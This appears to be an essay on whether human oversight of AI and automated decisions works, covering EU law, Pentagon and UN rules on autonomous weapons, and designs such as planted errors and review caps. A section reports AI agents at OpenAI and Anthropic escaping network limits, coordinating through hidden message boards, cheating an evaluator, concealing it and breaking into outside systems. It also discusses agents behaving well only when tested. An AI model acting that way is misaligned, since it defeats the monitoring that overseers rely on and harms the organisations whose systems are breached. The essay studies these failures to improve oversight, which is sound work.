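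At one hour each, those 50 cases would take one employee just over a working week. Reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts for ten minutes each would take more than 400 working weeks. Researchers also see the results of the agents they direct, so human supervision extends beyond the 50 cases. But for anything a researcher doesn't notice, people depend on software to choose what they see, as the Tang emperors depended on their messengers. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely did anything wrong or that the monitor missed most violations. To tell which, outsiders would need Anthropic to publish how many planted violations the monitor catches.

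*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking both how far automation has gone and whether oversight keeps pace with it. Anthropic has published one measure of this kind, the share of its AI research computing power that goes to safety. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for all its AI research and about 12% of the computing power for research done by AI. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Anthropic classified work as capability research if it served safety and capability equally, so the true shares may be higher. Neither share measures whether anyone would catch a dangerous error.

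There is also reason to worry before AL5. In February, Anthropic argued that its risk from automated research was under control. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument and judged that the evidence did not adequately support it. One of METR's objections was that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Reviewers would then have more work to check and less time to check it, even with a person formally in charge of every project.

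### Agents that act outside their instructions

In all these arrangements, an error is a mistake the system makes while doing its job. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered a different kind of problem with its agents. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise a report on the incident by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got past limits on their network access and communicated between runs that were supposed to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps.

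Such behaviour undermines the usual methods of estimating a catch rate, because the errors are no longer random. If auditors read a random tenth of an agent's session records and recognise every violation they read, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one when 20 sessions contain violations. But if they read only sessions that the agent can recognise as tests, and it breaks the rules only in the others, they will find none, however many they read. Planted errors have the same weakness if the agent can tell them from real ones.

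The reviewer may also see misleading information. A caseworker who spends half an hour on a doctored file is no better off than one who spends three minutes on it, and may be more confident. More time, training and authority would help most reviewers, but they don't solve this problem. The caseworker needs records that the system under review can't edit, and preferably a source hidden from it.

A third difficulty is that agents can communicate. An agent that finds a way around a rule can pass the method to the others, and many may then break the rule at once. The agents at OpenAI had used a shared message board, and after the company wiped it and restarted the evaluations, they built another within days.

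Yet part of the failure was ordinary. OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but, despite their expertise, did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search, which suggests that Anthropic's routine monitoring had not been enough.

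The incidents are weak evidence that agents would seize authority in everyday use. They happened around evaluations of hacking ability, where breaking into systems is partly the task, and people did eventually stop them. The UN panel makes the narrower and more convincing point that stopping this incident offers no assurance that people could control more capable systems. The slow and fast routes are also connected, because an institution that has delegated most of its monitoring to software would struggle to notice agents like these.

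### The pauses of 2026

Both companies then slowed some of their work. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* calls such steps pacing within a company, or putting safety before speed when the two conflict, and distinguishes this from agreements across the field.

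In late September, after another agent had got around a network restriction during training, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

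These decisions are evidence against a simple version of the competition argument, in which a company never slows down if it expects its rivals to continue. Both companies made a sacrifice that no law required. But they paused after a break-in that affected another company and drew public attention, and the slow route to catastrophe may never produce such an event. The companies also chose when to stop and resume. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi thinks both have made good decisions recently about what to release, but objects that developers relax their own safety rules too easily when a decision is pending.

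It is still unclear whether a wider pause is possible. In June, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, a day after OpenAI published a report arguing that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that each company can slow only its own work, and that outside evaluators can warn a laboratory but can't stop it.

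Users have meanwhile continued to delegate decisions to agents. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its main plans the following week. Software would then approve actions in work other than programming. The company based its safety case on tests of Claude Code, and programmers can usually run code to see whether it works. Someone who uses an agent to send letters or manage accounts has no such test, and may learn of a mistake only when someone complains.

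## Rules and designs meant to keep oversight effective

A rule can make weak review more expensive for the deployer or help reviewers catch more errors. A rule that does neither only adds paperwork, and a deployer can comply with it by keeping better records of nominal oversight.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act counts a system as high-risk if organisations use it in areas such as hiring, credit scoring, education or public benefits. Article 14 is addressed to the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable overseers to:

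- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- halt the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing each case or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

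The clause on automation bias is one of the few in law that name a psychological effect, but it requires only awareness of that effect. A lesson on the bias gave the students in Skitka's study only limited protection, and a warning in the manual would probably protect people less.

Whether Article 14 does more than add paperwork depends on how inspectors interpret "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure how well oversight works. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that the benefits office has a stop button and training certificates, but only an experiment would show whether its caseworkers stop wrong recommendations. Somebody would also have to choose a passing score for the experiment.

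The Act is stricter about software that identifies people remotely, for example from their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The second check adds little if both people tend to miss the same false matches. National or EU lawmakers can also exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider two checks disproportionate, even though a false match by these authorities can lead to someone being detained.

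A company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can't pass the fine on to the caseworker who signed, so nominal review loses part of the advantage it had in the blame-cost example. But each member state decides how far fines apply to public authorities, so a benefits office may face no fine.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, which entered into force six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028. The delay leaves time to write technical standards, which were not ready. It also gives deployers 16 more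 months in which they can cut review without breaking Article 14. In that time, an office that loses 15% of its caseworkers a year would replace about a fifth of them.

### When a score counts as the decision

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A deployer could try to avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this workaround harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

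A bank refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank might be unable to explain the score and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would not have made a decision. This is the kind of accountability sink that Davies describes.

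The ruling changes the incentive for companies that sell scores, since a nominal reviewer at the bank no longer protects them. But the court did not define "strongly". According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost every application for a consumer loan. In a less clear case, a judge would need to know how often bank staff lend to people with poor scores whose files otherwise look sound. Where the law permits an automated decision, the applicant's main protection is a right to human intervention, but the person who intervenes may also approve whatever the software recommends.

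The US Department of Homeland Security's AI policy has a similar problem with the word "solely". MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the revised policy still forbids staff to rely solely on AI for arrests, searches or denials of benefits. It requires human oversight when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, which is close to the SCHUFA test. However, the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the policy, including its bans, if the exception is lawful and the officer documents the reasons. An office in a hurry may therefore find it easier to get a waiver than to provide effective oversight.

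### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It is the source of the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

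The directive requires senior officials to approve most such weapons twice, before development and before fielding, and requires the military to test them under realistic conditions. It does not ban the weapons or require a human in the loop. Some systems are exempt, including supervised defences against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

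The two approvals discourage fielding a weapon without a human approver by making it slower and more expensive. But they don't apply to a missile fired at a target that people selected, or to software that only helps people select targets. The strike on the school in Minab would therefore not have needed the approvals, no matter how little the people in the chain had checked.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon revised the directive in 2026. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued in July that the directive's definitions should be updated because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials had received deadlines for setting it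 up. A command devoted to these weapons would probably send more of them for review, creating pressure to shorten the review or use the waiver.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) met for 30 days to agree on the elements of a possible instrument. A draft from December 2025, published by the CCW GGE (2026), included the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

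The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair's summary lists a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability. Austria's delegate complained at the meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

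The Insider's *США и Россия исключили из проекта правил для ИИ-оружия обязательную проверку цели* summarises a Washington Post report on changes to draft rules for AI weapons. On the last day, American and Russian delegates reportedly spent about 15 hours pressing for the changes behind closed doors. The final text no longer includes a requirement that a person check targets selected by AI before a strike, or provisions that the weapons work predictably and reliably.

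An inspector could have checked whether the human verification requirement was met more easily than whether humans had "control", so losing that requirement is a setback. Still, the reviewers at Minab might have met it by consulting the same wrong entry.

The remaining wording is weak because states interpret it differently. Russia supports human control but wants each state to choose the form that control takes. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

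The review conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a two-year mandate for new rules. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

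The talks have not yet changed any army's incentives, but the experts may still recommend a binding protocol. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026), but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

Some observers want states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons in a separate process that a few opponents can't block. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did this and got strong treaties, but the United States and Russia joined neither. A treaty without the main producers could still discourage others from buying autonomous weapons, but it would do less to limit a race between the armies most likely to build them.

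### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also set limits in its contract. Anthropic's Pentagon contract barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop these limits, and he gave the company until 27 February to agree.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that operate with no person involved, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not rule out such weapons in the future, and offered to help with research to make them more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with what AI can infer from data the government can legally buy.

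The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, but that elected governments and their commanders, not a company, should decide how to use lawful tools. This objection is serious because voters can't remove Anthropic's managers, and a commander needs to know that software will not become unavailable during an operation. But if the Pentagon really had no interest in either use, accepting the limits would have had little downside for it apart from the precedent.

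Shortly before the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After it passed, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. The contract language it published bars using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, doesn't generally require a human in the loop, so the limit may rule out little, and the Pentagon can change that policy.

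A supplier's refusal therefore doesn't make it harder to remove people from decisions unless rival suppliers also refuse. It also doesn't help the people who remain catch more errors. The war with Iran began the day after the deadline, while Central Command was using Claude. Neither of Anthropic's limits covered a system that leaves approval to a hurried officer.

### Should the law require a human at all?

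Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies make matters worse. An agency can justify adopting a flawed system by saying a person will supervise it, instead of having to defend the system itself, and then blame that person when the system fails.

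Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it must show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not proceed without democratic approval. This would change incentives more than Article 14 does, because an agency with no evidence could not use the system.

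The proposal has drawbacks. A small agency may be unable to afford an experiment, and evidence from one office may not apply to another. Claimants also wait longer for a system that might treat them better than the current staff do. A fair process would also require evidence about the existing human decisions.

The evidence needed to show that oversight works depends on what the overseer is there to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles an overseer can have. The table applies them to the benefits office, and its last column suggests how to check each one.

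| Job | What the caseworker does | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes wrong or biased recommendations | Measure her catch rate |
| Resilience | Takes over when the software fails | Run drills without it |
| Justificatory | Gives the claimant reasons | Compare the reasons with the file |
| Dignitary | Treats the claimant as a person | Ask claimants |
| Accountability | Answers for the decision | Ask whether she could have changed it |
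| Stand-in | Shows that somebody is involved | Her presence is enough |
| Friction | Slows the process down | Time the decisions |
| Warm body | Keeps a job that software could take | Look at the payroll |
| Interface | Helps claimants use the system | Count completed claims |

A caseworker who catches no errors may still be useful, for example by explaining a refusal to a frightened claimant. But a law that only requires "a human in the loop" lets the deployer choose the cheapest role for that person, which is usually a stand-in who is there just to show that a human is involved. Some roles also conflict. A caseworker told to keep the queue moving can't also slow decisions down. One who is held accountable without having control is in a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the system's failures.

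Crootof and colleagues warn, in a passage that the EDPS quotes, that hybrid systems of people and software can "all too easily foster the worst of both worlds", because the person slows the software down and the software moves too fast for the person to think. They want lawmakers to state what job the person is there to do and to regulate the whole system around that job. Green's test also requires a stated job, since nobody can prove that oversight works without first deciding what it is for.

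### Planted errors

Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether human overseers catch mistakes. Airports have long used software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

If the benefits office plants 12 errors a day among its 1,200 flagged claims and caseworkers spend half an hour on each file, the test takes six hours of staff time a day, or one caseworker's working day. The office would have 100 results within nine working days. If caseworkers caught 80 of those errors, their true catch rate for such errors would probably be between 71% and 87%. Getting 100 results for each of 100 caseworkers would take more than three years, so the method can measure the office's overall catch rate much sooner than each caseworker's.

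Planting errors may also help people stay alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planting enough errors to double their rate from 1% to 2% would probably not change much, though, and planting far more would take time from real cases.

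Good results on planted errors can mislead. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had smuggled mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners had been seeing planted images for years. The investigators tested the whole checkpoint, including body searches, and were trying to deceive people. Test data can also be dangerous in a live system, as NORAD's false alarm in 1979 showed.

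### A judgement before the advice

A reviewer who records her own answer before seeing the AI's has to look at the evidence. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. People using these designs relied less on wrong advice than people who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Participants also tended to dislike the designs that helped most, so deployers can expect complaints.

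People who must commit to an answer before seeing an AI's advice may reject more of its good advice as well as more of its bad advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who committed to an answer first agreed less with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. This design therefore suits decisions where following bad advice is much worse than rejecting good advice.

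It also requires a full review each time, which removes most of the savings that led the deployer to buy the software. The benefits office could apply it to a random 120 of its 1,200 files, which would occupy ten caseworkers. That sample wouldn't directly protect the other claimants, but it would show how often people and the software disagree and keep the caseworkers in practice.

### Caps and the right to refuse

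After reports in the 1980s that American laboratory technicians were rushing through smear tests for cervical cancer, Congress tightened the rules. A technician may now examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows nearly five minutes per slide. Laboratories must also re-examine at least 10% of the slides that technicians judged normal, which addresses errors of omission.

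A cap on the number of files each reviewer handles per day stops the deployer from saving money by making the same staff work faster. At 12 files a day per caseworker, the benefits office would have to employ 100 caseworkers or flag fewer files. But the cap works only if the law also forbids decisions without review, since otherwise the office can stop using reviewers. A manager may also treat the maximum as a target, and a reviewer who has half an hour for a file can still approve it after one minute.

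Time to review a decision is of little use to an approver who expects to be dismissed for refusing. A deployer could bar her superior from punishing refusals and require anyone who overrules her to sign for the override.

Direct evidence on such protection is scarce, but people seem more likely to refuse when they see others refuse. In the standard version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 26 of 40 participants gave what they believed were electric shocks up to the maximum. When two apparent fellow participants refused to continue, only 4 of 40 went that far. A reviewer who sees colleagues refuse without consequences may also find it easier to refuse, although a doubtful file is less vivid than the shouts of pain Milgram's participants heard.

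Protecting reviewers who refuse also protects those who refuse out of laziness or excessive caution. Planted cases can help identify them if some of the cases are correct, because a reviewer who rejects correct cases as often as wrong ones is not exercising judgement.

### Automatic halts

Software can stop itself when something measurable goes wrong, for example when the number of blocked payments doubles overnight. This protects people even if nobody is watching. The deployer has to choose the threshold in advance, and a slow rise in wrong decisions may never reach it. The EDPS also warns against assuming that a system will hand over control in unusual situations, because it may not detect them or may have no mechanism for the handover.

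A halt can make a crisis worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Both limits took effect on two of the first four trading days, and the second time the market was open for less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the rule that night. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the market closed.

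Stopping an AI system must also be safe. A benefits office that halts its software can keep paying everyone for a week, though it will overpay some people. A power grid or an aircraft in flight needs something to take over control, and if a person takes over, they need recent practice at doing so.

### A second AI as challenger

A deployer can have another AI look for reasons to reject each recommendation, as Central Command now does with Maven. This costs little per case and can direct a reviewer to the weak point in a long file. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two copies of a model argued for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

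Both debaters could read the story and quote from it, and one of them always defended the right answer. But in practice, a challenger may share the first model's mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

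Buying the challenger from another developer is therefore only a partial defence against common-cause failure. The challenger also needs evidence that the first system didn't use, such as recent satellite images instead of the target database, and somebody has to pay to collect that evidence and keep it current. A challenger that objects to everything also fails, because reviewers learn to dismiss its warnings.
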